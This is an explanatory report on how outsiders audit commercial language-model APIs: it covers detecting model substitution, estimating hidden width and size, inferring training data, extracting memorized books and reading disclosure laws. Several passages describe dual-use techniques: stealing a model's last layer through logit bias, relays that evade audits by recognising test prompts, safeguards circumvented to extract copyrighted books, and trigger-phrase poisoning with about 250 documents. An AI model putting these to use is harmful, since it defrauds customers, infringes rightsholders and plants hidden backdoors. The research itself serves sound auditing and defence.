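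To find out whether an MMD of 0.65 is large, the inspector uses a permutation test, which mixes all 20 answers together, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and computes the MMD again. If both sides run the same model, the labels "reference" and "API" are arbitrary, so the MMD of the real split should be typical of random splits. There are 184,756 ways to deal the 20 answers, and 3,652 of them give an MMD of at least 0.65, so the p-value is 0.02. An inspector who decided in advance to accept a 5% risk of a false accusation would conclude that the two sides differ, while one who accepted only a 1% risk would have to collect more answers.

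The power of a test is the share of real changes that it detects. With ten replies per prompt, Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against changes such as rounding the weights or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later. Power varied widely between models. The test detected 8-bit rounding of the weights every time in Llama 3.1 70B but only 8% of the time in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%. It always detected the replacement of a model with one from another family, but missed swaps between some Llama models about a quarter of the time.

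Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider, and these came from nine companies selling access to four Llama models. Eleven endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and half precision. The endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

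On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Many changes can produce the same MMD, so it doesn't show what caused the difference. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference version's, but a different sampling setting could explain that as well as a different model could.

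An inspector who holds the weights can use more sensitive tests. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that ranks a single reply from the API among about 100 replies from a local copy, by the probability that the local copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to land at any rank. Nobody outside the developer can run this test on a closed model.

### Watching for silent changes

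A provider may change or replace a model after it passes a test. xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. The company blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An inspector has to test constantly to catch such changes, but collecting 250 replies an hour from each of several hundred endpoints would cost too much.

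Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so they average them over many requests and compare the averages with those from an earlier period, using a permutation test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights changes nearly all of the weights, so even an irrelevant prompt is usually enough to detect the change.

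They compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The score in the table is the probability that a method rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
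| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Many of the alterations were deliberately tiny, down to a single step of fine-tuning, so the low score for Model Equality Testing doesn't contradict the earlier results.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise over 400 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they reported a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. They still found 37 suspected changes, including 34 in open models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

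No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which was probably just a correction to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

The larger obstacle is that most providers don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them. According to Cai and colleagues, in spring 2025 OpenAI's API returned the top 20 log probabilities and Anthropic's returned none.

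### Honest sellers that fail and dishonest ones that pass

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt often give different replies. Processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on which other customers' requests they are handling, and the order affects rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the fifth decimal place can determine which one the model chooses, and everything after that token may change. Cai and colleagues set several services to choose the most probable token every time, which removes the deliberate randomness, and compared the replies with those of local copies. Over 100 prompts, the replies never matched exactly, so a mismatch alone does not prove fraud.

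Model Equality Testing tolerates much of this noise because it compares whole sets of replies, though Cai and colleagues warn that different serving software can still produce false alarms. Changing the system prompt or the temperature (which controls how random the replies are) causes far more trouble. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on endpoints serving the claimed model and on endpoints serving a substitute, using six combinations of settings that a business might choose, such as a customer-support prompt.

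| Method | False alarms on honest endpoints | Substitutes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint (how replies shift when the prompt changes slightly) | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| LLMmap (a classifier trained on replies to fixed questions) | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| IRIS (biases in supposedly random output) | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| KBF (obscure facts) | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

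Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged only 1 of 16 honest endpoints when the settings matched. Whether its 29 false alarms count as errors depends on what the customer paid for, because the test checks whether two sets of replies have the same distribution, and a new system prompt does change the distribution. Researchers disagree about what to count. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) counts a false alarm only when an honest endpoint uses the reference settings, so false-alarm rates from different studies may not be comparable.

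Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, identifies a model by asking about facts at the edge of its knowledge. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and no model answers very obscure questions consistently. KBF uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers the same way each time, often wrongly, while other models answer differently. In a test on four models, each repeated its own recorded answers to such questions 84–93% of the time, and the other models matched them 44–79% of the time. A wrong number that only one model keeps giving is good evidence of its identity. The inspector can generate new questions for each audit, so a relay can't simply memorize the test. The perfect record in the table comes from the method's inventors, who chose the settings.

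Rounding the weights is harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the text of original and rounded models, and their accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%. Benchmarks did little better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Detection also depends heavily on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which introduced IRIS, compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a small Qwen model. With a prompt that allowed very varied replies, 42% of the 4-bit model's replies looked suspicious. With a prompt that led to more predictable replies, only 6% did, close to the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

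A dishonest relay can also send only some of its requests to the cheap model. If a fraction ε of the replies comes from the substitute, the average reply moves ε of the way towards it. The MMD is a squared distance, so it falls to ε² times what it would be if every reply were substituted. For a relay that substitutes a fifth of its replies, that is a twenty-fifth. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the replies came from a rounded model, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution about as often as it wrongly flagged honest providers.

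Other methods need more substitution or more queries to work. IRIS's planning formula gives the number of queries needed to see at least one suspicious reply from the substitute with probability 1 − δ:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here q is the share of the substitute's replies that look suspicious. For q = 0.42, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the answer is 72 queries. An accusation would need more than 72, because a genuine model also gives a suspicious reply about once in 20, so one such reply proves little. KBF reached 95% power once a relay diverted 15–34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of the same class, the relay had to divert 22–55%. All these figures assume that the relay picks the requests it diverts at random. A relay that recognises test prompts can send them to the real model and pass every time.

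Providers sometimes disclose that they switch models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. A test built on fragments of Wikipedia would probably never trigger these safeguards, so it would measure only Fable 5. A test full of prompts that do trigger them would detect the switching that Anthropic had already announced. Comparing a relay with Anthropic's own API should show no difference, because both should switch on the same prompts. That result is right for a hospital that wants the service Anthropic sells, but it would mislead a researcher who attributes every answer to Fable 5.

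Agents, which act by calling software tools, need a different test because many services return only the tool call and discard any text the model wrote with it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compare which tools a model chooses, again using an MMD and a permutation test. They detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models they tried, with false alarms in 7% of cases when the provider had added a system prompt. Token counts can help explain such alarms, because if the API counts many more input tokens than the customer sent, someone has probably added a prompt. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking identity from reasoning summaries alone for services that reveal little else.

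### What the audits of resellers found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These are unofficial resellers that offer leading models in countries where the developers don't sell them. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

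On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services that Zhang and colleagues examined closely. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity check and three more gave noticeably different replies. The researchers take a drop in accuracy as evidence that a service doesn't reproduce the official one, which could be due to a fault. They call it evidence of substitution only when the replies match another specific model, and even then they don't claim to know what the operator intended.

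Some of the 11 failures may be false alarms, because the researchers used LLMmap, which wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints when Fang and colleagues tested it. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight failures. The sharp drop in performance on the medical questions is much harder to dismiss, and it would matter to a hospital whatever the cause.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints from six relays with their method and flagged seven, six of them for Claude models. The official Claude Opus 4.6 endpoint gave answers that differed from its earlier ones on 4.3% of 681 questions. Allowing for sampling error raises the threshold to just over 6%. One relay's answers differed on 47.9% of the questions, which is very unlikely to be chance, while two others were near the threshold at 8.2% and 9.0%. With a 5% error rate, chance could account for one or two of the seven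 flags.

The most suggestive result comes from seven relays that each sold the same Claude models at two prices. The cheaper version of Opus failed the check on five relays, and the more expensive version failed on one. System prompts or software differences would not obviously produce this pattern, although they could if a relay used a different supplier for each price tier. An official reference makes such checks affordable. Even for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an audit costs about $0.67 once the inspector has prepared the questions.

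### Measuring a hidden layer from outside

An API can also reveal how a model is built. Before producing logits, a model condenses everything it has computed about the next token into a list of d numbers, h. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d numbers:

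z = Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

The w's are the columns of W. They are the same for every prompt, and only the h's change. Every set of logits the model can produce is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns, so all of them lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens, the width is one and the single column is (2, 1, −1), then every output lies on one line. The model could produce (4, 2, −2) or (−6, −3, 3) but never (1, 1, 1).

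To find d, the inspector collects the logits for n different prompts and puts them side by side in a matrix Z. Since Z = WH, where H has only d rows, the rank of Z (the number of independent directions in it) can't exceed d. The singular values of Z measure how far the data extend along perpendicular directions, in decreasing order. In exact arithmetic, all those after the d-th would be zero. Rounding errors make them tiny instead, so the inspector estimates d by counting the values before the sudden drop.

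If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, logits from 5,000 prompts will give 4,096 substantial singular values and 904 close to zero. The drop after the 4,096th value gives the width. With only 4,000 prompts there would be no drop, and the inspector would learn only that the width is at least 4,000.

Commercial APIs did not return all 100,000 logits, but in early 2024 OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Customers could combine these two features to work out a token's logit relative to the top token's. Suppose a token's logit is 12 below that of the top token. Adding a bias of 20 puts it 8 above, and the API now returns log probabilities for both. Turning logits into log probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's logit, so the difference is still 8, and subtracting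 the bias of 20 gives the original difference of −12.

Each request can measure four tokens this way, with the fifth place going to the top token for comparison, so a full set of logits takes 25,000 requests. Finding the width takes far fewer requests than collecting full sets for 5,000 prompts, because any 5,000 tokens will show the same drop. Measuring 5,000 tokens for each of 5,000 prompts, four at a time, takes 6.25 million requests. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated that 4,096 full sets would cost $512, or about $5 per million requests. At that rate, finding the width alone would cost around $31.

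Two groups showed in March 2024 that this works on commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested it on six open models. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions. They then measured the widths of OpenAI's ada (1,024), babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536), all of which OpenAI confirmed. They also measured two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly but agreed not to publish the numbers. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

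For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also recovered the whole last layer, apart from an unknown d × d transformation, for under $20. The method reaches only this layer, and they saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier ones. The width alone doesn't give the number of layers or the total number of weights.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The simplest defence is to remove the bias option. Refusing only requests that combine biases with log probabilities would leave the attack possible but make it about ten times as expensive. A provider could also mislead the inspector by adding dummy columns to W that hardly affect the answers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 this way, so even a clean drop in the singular values does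 not prove a model's width if the provider wants to deceive. Finlayson and colleagues regretted the prospect of restrictions. The space in which a model's logits lie also works as a signature, which customers could use to check which model is answering and whether it has changed.

### Estimating size in 2026

Inspectors can roughly estimate a closed model's size from how accurately it answers questions about obscure facts. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so it has to store that fact, and storing more facts takes more weights. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 open models of known size. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights, and Li used this relation to estimate the size of closed models from their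 accuracy.

Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 61.9%. The gap of 18.6 points corresponds to a ratio of 10^(18.6/15.9), or about 15, between their estimated numbers of weights. Li estimates that Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion weights and Opus 4.8 has 236 billion.

Neither figure is precise. The 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, and is probably too narrow, because only two of the open models used for calibration had more than about a trillion weights. When Li estimated each open model's size from the other 92, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The estimate was about 490 billion for a 70-billion-weight model from Nvidia, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

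Refusals are the main reason to doubt the figure for Opus 4.8. The test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and every five points lost this way halve the estimated size. With extended reasoning off, Li's estimates for the Opus series fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8, while the models refused increasingly often. Anthropic may well have changed the models' caution rather than their size, so estimates for cautious models are better read as minimums.

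The other common approach estimates a model's size from its price and speed, because a larger model costs more to run and produces tokens more slowly on the same hardware. The error is also at least a factor of two, because the inspector has to guess the hardware, how the weights are rounded and how many requests the provider processes at once. Since the two methods go wrong for different reasons, an estimate is more reliable when both support it.

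Shared mistakes can show how models are related, even when their sizes remain uncertain. Two models that give the same wrong answers about obscure facts probably have a common origin. Li found that each release in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5, shared fewer than a tenth of such errors with its predecessor, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model each time rather than just fine-tuning it.

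## Finding out what a model was trained on

Knowing which model is answering, and roughly how large it is, doesn't tell the hospital what the developer trained it on. The adviser wants to know because the fine-tuning data may contain slanted examples about cloud companies, and because the developer's crawlers may have collected the hospital's documents, including patients' discharge letters that a contractor left on an open server. The letters are easier to look for than the slanted examples because the hospital has copies.

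### Testing for one document

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tried it on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of the datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

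Tests of whether a language model was trained on a text usually start with the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token based on the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in that data. But a standard consent form has a low loss even if it wasn't, because hospitals everywhere use nearly the same words. Researchers have tried to correct for this by looking only at the least probable tokens, by comparing the loss with another model's, or by checking whether small edits to the text raise the loss.

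These corrections rarely work on language models. Developers train on trillions of tokens and typically use each text only once, so a single document leaves little trace. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested the methods on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. One method, Min-K% Prob, had scored about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing, at telling Wikipedia articles in the training data from newer ones. The score fell to about 0.5 when the training and unseen articles came from the same period. The method also scored 0.7 at telling unseen older articles from the newer ones, although the models had trained on neither group, which showed that it had been detecting the articles' age.

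Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that even a much better method would not be enough. Anyone who accuses a developer has to show that the test rarely accuses an innocent one. For a document x, that means knowing the false positive rate:

FPR = Pr(the test flags x | the developer trained the model without x)

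To measure the test's false positive rate, someone would have to train the model many times without x and count how often the test still flagged it. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the training method, and couldn't afford the training runs.

Running the test on other unseen documents measures its false alarm rate for those documents, not for the one in question. Suppose models trained without a certain letter still give it a low loss half the time, by chance in training, but always give other unseen letters a high loss. Checking the other letters would turn up no false alarms, even though the true rate for this letter is one half.

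The other documents also have to resemble x in everything except whether the model was trained on them. Later documents differ in date, as the Wikipedia test showed. An inspector could use documents from just before and just after the model's cutoff, the date when the developer says it stopped collecting data, but could then test only documents from those few weeks. The developer may also have last crawled the website a year earlier, so the documents from just before the cutoff might not be in the training data.

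Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can also mislead, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and was equally likely to publish "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the novel, would still assign a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter.

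### Planting a random string

Zhang and colleagues show that the comparison is sound if the owner creates it by lottery before the developer collects the data. The hospital could do this for its future web pages:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same length and format.
2. Draw one of them at random, hide it in the code of a web page, and keep the other 999 secret.
3. When a new model comes out, measure its loss on all 1,000 strings and rank them.

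If the developer didn't train on the page, nothing connects the model to the string that the hospital drew, so that string is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The probability that it has the lowest loss by luck is therefore 1/1,000, or p = 0.001. In general, the probability that the planted string ranks among the first k of N candidates by luck is at most k/N, so tenth place would give p = 0.01. The hospital doesn't need to know anything about the developer's data or retrain a model.

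If an owner draws a string independently for each of two pages and both strings rank first, p = 0.000001. But an owner who tests one string on 50 models that were not trained on it has about a 5% chance of seeing it rank first at least once, so the owner should report every model tested.

The string must carry no information, or people might quote it elsewhere. It probably also has to be repeated on many pages to leave a trace in the model. A developer that filters out random-looking text will remove it. A poor rank therefore doesn't clear the developer. The test also needs the model's log probabilities for text the inspector supplies, and it can't help with letters that leaked last year.

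Owners can also watermark their prose by using a secret random key to favour certain words slightly. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such a watermark in a model when as little as 5% of the training text carried it. A hospital's text would make up less than 5% of a web crawl, but a company that sells fine-tuning data might well supply that much of a customer's training set.

### Pooling weak evidence

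Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained on a whole collection by combining many signals that are too weak to use alone. Suppose training on a letter shifts its score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Comparing the scores of one training letter and one unseen letter would identify the training letter only 53% of the time. With 100 letters of each kind, the expected difference between the average scores would give a p-value of about 0.24, and with 1,000 of each, about 0.01.

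In Maini and colleagues' procedure, the owner supplies a suspect set of texts and, from the same source, a private set that the developer cannot have seen. The inspector splits both sets in half, computes 52 membership scores for every text in the first halves, and fits a linear model to separate the two sets by these scores. The inspector then applies the model to the second halves and uses a t-test to compare its average output for each set. The t-test uses fresh texts so that noise the linear model fitted in the first halves is not mistaken for a finding.

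Maini and colleagues tried this on all 20 parts of the Pile, the public dataset used to train Pythia. With 1,000 texts, p was below 0.1 for every part, and for more than half of the parts about 100 texts were enough. They got no false alarms when neither set had been in the training data. A threshold of 0.1 is too lenient for an accusation, since it allows a false alarm in one of every ten tests on texts the model wasn't trained on, but many of the p-values were far smaller.

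The method worked partly because the Pile was already divided into matching training and unseen parts. Most owners have only unpublished drafts to use for comparison, and these are usually less polished than their published work. But if the contractor exposed only the hospital's letters with odd record numbers, the even-numbered ones would make an almost perfect comparison set. And since nobody quotes discharge letters, the model couldn't have learned them from quotations elsewhere, as it could with Harry Potter.

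The hospital would still need the loss, which many APIs don't provide. Maini and colleagues suggest that a court or another arbiter could obtain it. Two later methods don't need it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only the model's answers, but its method fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the collection and measures how far its output shifts on the rest, because the shift is larger for texts the model had already trained on. The inspector still needs similar texts that the model hasn't seen to judge whether a shift is unusually large.

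### Estimating the mix from the tokenizer

An inspector who wants to know what kinds of text a developer used, rather than which documents, may need only one public file. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is trained separately from the model. In the common design, software starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, producing an ordered list of merges. Developers of closed models often publish this list so that customers can estimate their bills.

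Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order of the merges to work out what was in the sample. Suppose the sample was a mix of English and computer code, with a share α of English. In English, "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times per 1,000 bytes and a double space 5 times. In code, the figures are 10 and 40. If the tokenizer merged the double space first, it must have been the more common pair in the mix:

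5α + 40(1 − α) ≥ 30α + 10(1 − α)

So α is at most 30/55, and English made up no more than 55% of the sample. Every later merge adds more such inequalities, and together they narrow the possible mixes to a very small range. Real counts are noisy and the inequalities sometimes conflict, so Hayase and colleagues look for the mix that violates them least.

They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes, 100 for each kind of mix. The errors below are converted from their mean squared errors.

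| Mix to be estimated | Typical error per category | Error of random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 0.015 percentage points | 12 points |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 points | 12 points |
| 5 sources (web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers, code) | 1.3 points | 20 points |
| 10 natural languages, counting pairs in Wikipedia when the tokenizer's sample came from the wider web | 1.7 points | 12 points |

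The last row is closest to a real inspection, because an outsider has to guess what the developer's French or Russian text looked like. An error of 1.7 points is still small enough to detect large changes between models. Hayase and colleagues estimate that non-English text rose from 3.2% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer to 39.0% for GPT-4o's. Code made up 62.6% of the tokenizer's data for GPT-3.5 and 57.5% for the first two generations of Claude. For Claude 3, Anthropic switched to a tokenizer that it did not publish.

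The larger uncertainty is that the developer may not have trained the model on the same mix of data as the tokenizer. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the data for its first Llama model, but the estimate from the tokenizer is 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta used a separate, book-heavy sample for the tokenizer. Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 has the same one as GPT-3.5, and Meta built Llama 3's by adding 27,744 merges to GPT-3.5's list. The merge list also contains no information about fine-tuning, so the adviser can't use it to find slanted examples about cloud companies.

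### Text that the model has memorized

A model that recites a long passage word for word must have trained on it in some form. The test needs no comparison set, because such a match is practically impossible by chance. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A good summary of a book doesn't prove the model trained on it, since the model could have learned the plot from reviews.

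Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book and had the model keep continuing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got around their safeguards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 nearly identical words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

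| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of Ahmed and colleagues' attempts recovered 10% or less of a book, even though they mostly chose books that an open Llama model was known to have memorized. As a control, they included a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' cutoffs, and recovered none of it from any of them.

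A low share doesn't mean that a model has memorized little. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more when they restarted it at each chapter. They also used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the developers. If a model recited one of the hospital's discharge letters, that would be close to proof that it was trained on the letter, but the hospital could conclude very little from failing to get one.

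Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce more of its training data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of other books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Even models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors.

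Cooper (2026) calls these headline figures invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper, who also worked on the study with Ahmed, wrote the note after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the result in court. Liu and colleagues generated 100 passages from every summary and counted any match of five or more words with any part of the book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by chance. Each summary was also about half as long as the original passage and kept its order, so it could reveal some of the wording. Liu and colleagues removed five-word overlaps with the summary, but this doesn't catch shorter hints.

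Cooper also says that the paper lacks control experiments. One version reports two, which compare the books with unrelated texts and put the level of chance matches well below the main results. It also breaks the matches down by length, which shows that the headline figures greatly overstate how much text the models had demonstrably memorized. In the tests on new authors, the models reproduced 48.5% of the average book by the five-word measure, but only 5.6% of that text, or roughly 3% of a book, was in passages of more than 50 words. GPT-4o still reproduced 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games* in passages of more than 50 words, and Cooper accepts that long passages are real extraction.

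Even a perfect recitation doesn't show where the developer got the text, because popular books are widely quoted and pirated online. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the passages they had recovered. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither collection, which suggests the developers used complete copies of the books.

### What developers have to publish

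Disclosure laws could in principle save outsiders all this work. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, which must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning.

| Type of data | What the developer must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
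| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its kind | Names of smaller ones |
| Web pages it crawled | Crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and whether they were text, images, audio or video | Who supplied them, and which works |
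| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which products | Which conversations |
| Text generated by AI models | Names of models on the market, and information about any others | The text itself |
| Examples written or labelled by paid workers | A description | The examples and the workers' instructions |

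The developer does not have to give the proportions of the mix, and it reports the amount of text only as one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. The hospital's website would almost certainly fall outside the top 10% of domains. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a particular domain, but this is voluntary. A phrase like "conversations written by contractors" could cover slanted examples about cloud companies.

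Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for not complying. The Office checks whether developers have filled in the template correctly, but not whether they used a particular work. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

Early compliance was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI when they searched in January 2026. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and graded all five on up to 242 points. The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency, while Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33%. Microsoft answered a question about its data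 by saying that it follows the laws on personal information. The researchers couldn't compare the documents with the training data, so a high grade doesn't show that a summary is true.

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's AI law database entry, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, it requires developers of generative AI to document their datasets, including the sources, the types of content and any modifications. It exempts systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published disclosures by the deadline. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on each of the law's 12 categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both companies describe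 their data in broad terms, without detailing particular datasets. The law requires only a "high-level summary" and sets no specific penalty for noncompliance, but xAI still sued to overturn it.

### Searching the data in a copyright case

A lawsuit can give an outsider much more access to the data than either law. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it told a court they had agreed on rules for inspecting its training data. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine it at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to leave phones and cameras outside, and could take notes but not copy the data into them.

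With this access, an inspector can search for a title or a sentence and get a direct answer rather than a p-value. But the search is slow and depends on the developer's cooperation. In November 2024, *The New York Times* told the court in its own case against OpenAI that its team had spent more than 150 hours searching the company's data, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased work stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the work, but not the original folders or some of the file names. It blamed the loss on a change that the newspaper's side had requested.

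Only the parties to the case can inspect the data, usually only to search for their own works, and confidentiality orders keep most of what they find from everyone else. The developer may also no longer have all the data. OpenAI, for example, had deleted two collections of books used for GPT-3 before the authors sued. And a search can't show that the files on the computer are the ones used to train the model. Cryptographic proofs of training data are meant to show this.

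Finding a book in the training data also doesn't show whether the model can reproduce it. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the first two American rulings on training language models, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, the judges remarked that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. In a case the music rights organization GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court held that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026. A plaintiff may therefore want both a search of the data and evidence from the model's output.

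### When the data look harmless

If the hospital's adviser could search all the training data, including the fine-tuning data, they would easily recognise a file that rewarded the model for recommending the developer's own cloud company, but they might not recognise text that had been planted deliberately.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic and partners including the UK AI Security Institute, shows that about 250 documents added to the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This number was about the same for every model size tested. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models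 hard to poison.

At 1,000 tokens per document, 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents, so the 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. An inspector who read 10,000 random documents would have a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. A search for the trigger phrase would find all 250, but only the attacker knows the phrase, and a developer that receives its data encrypted can't search the documents at all.

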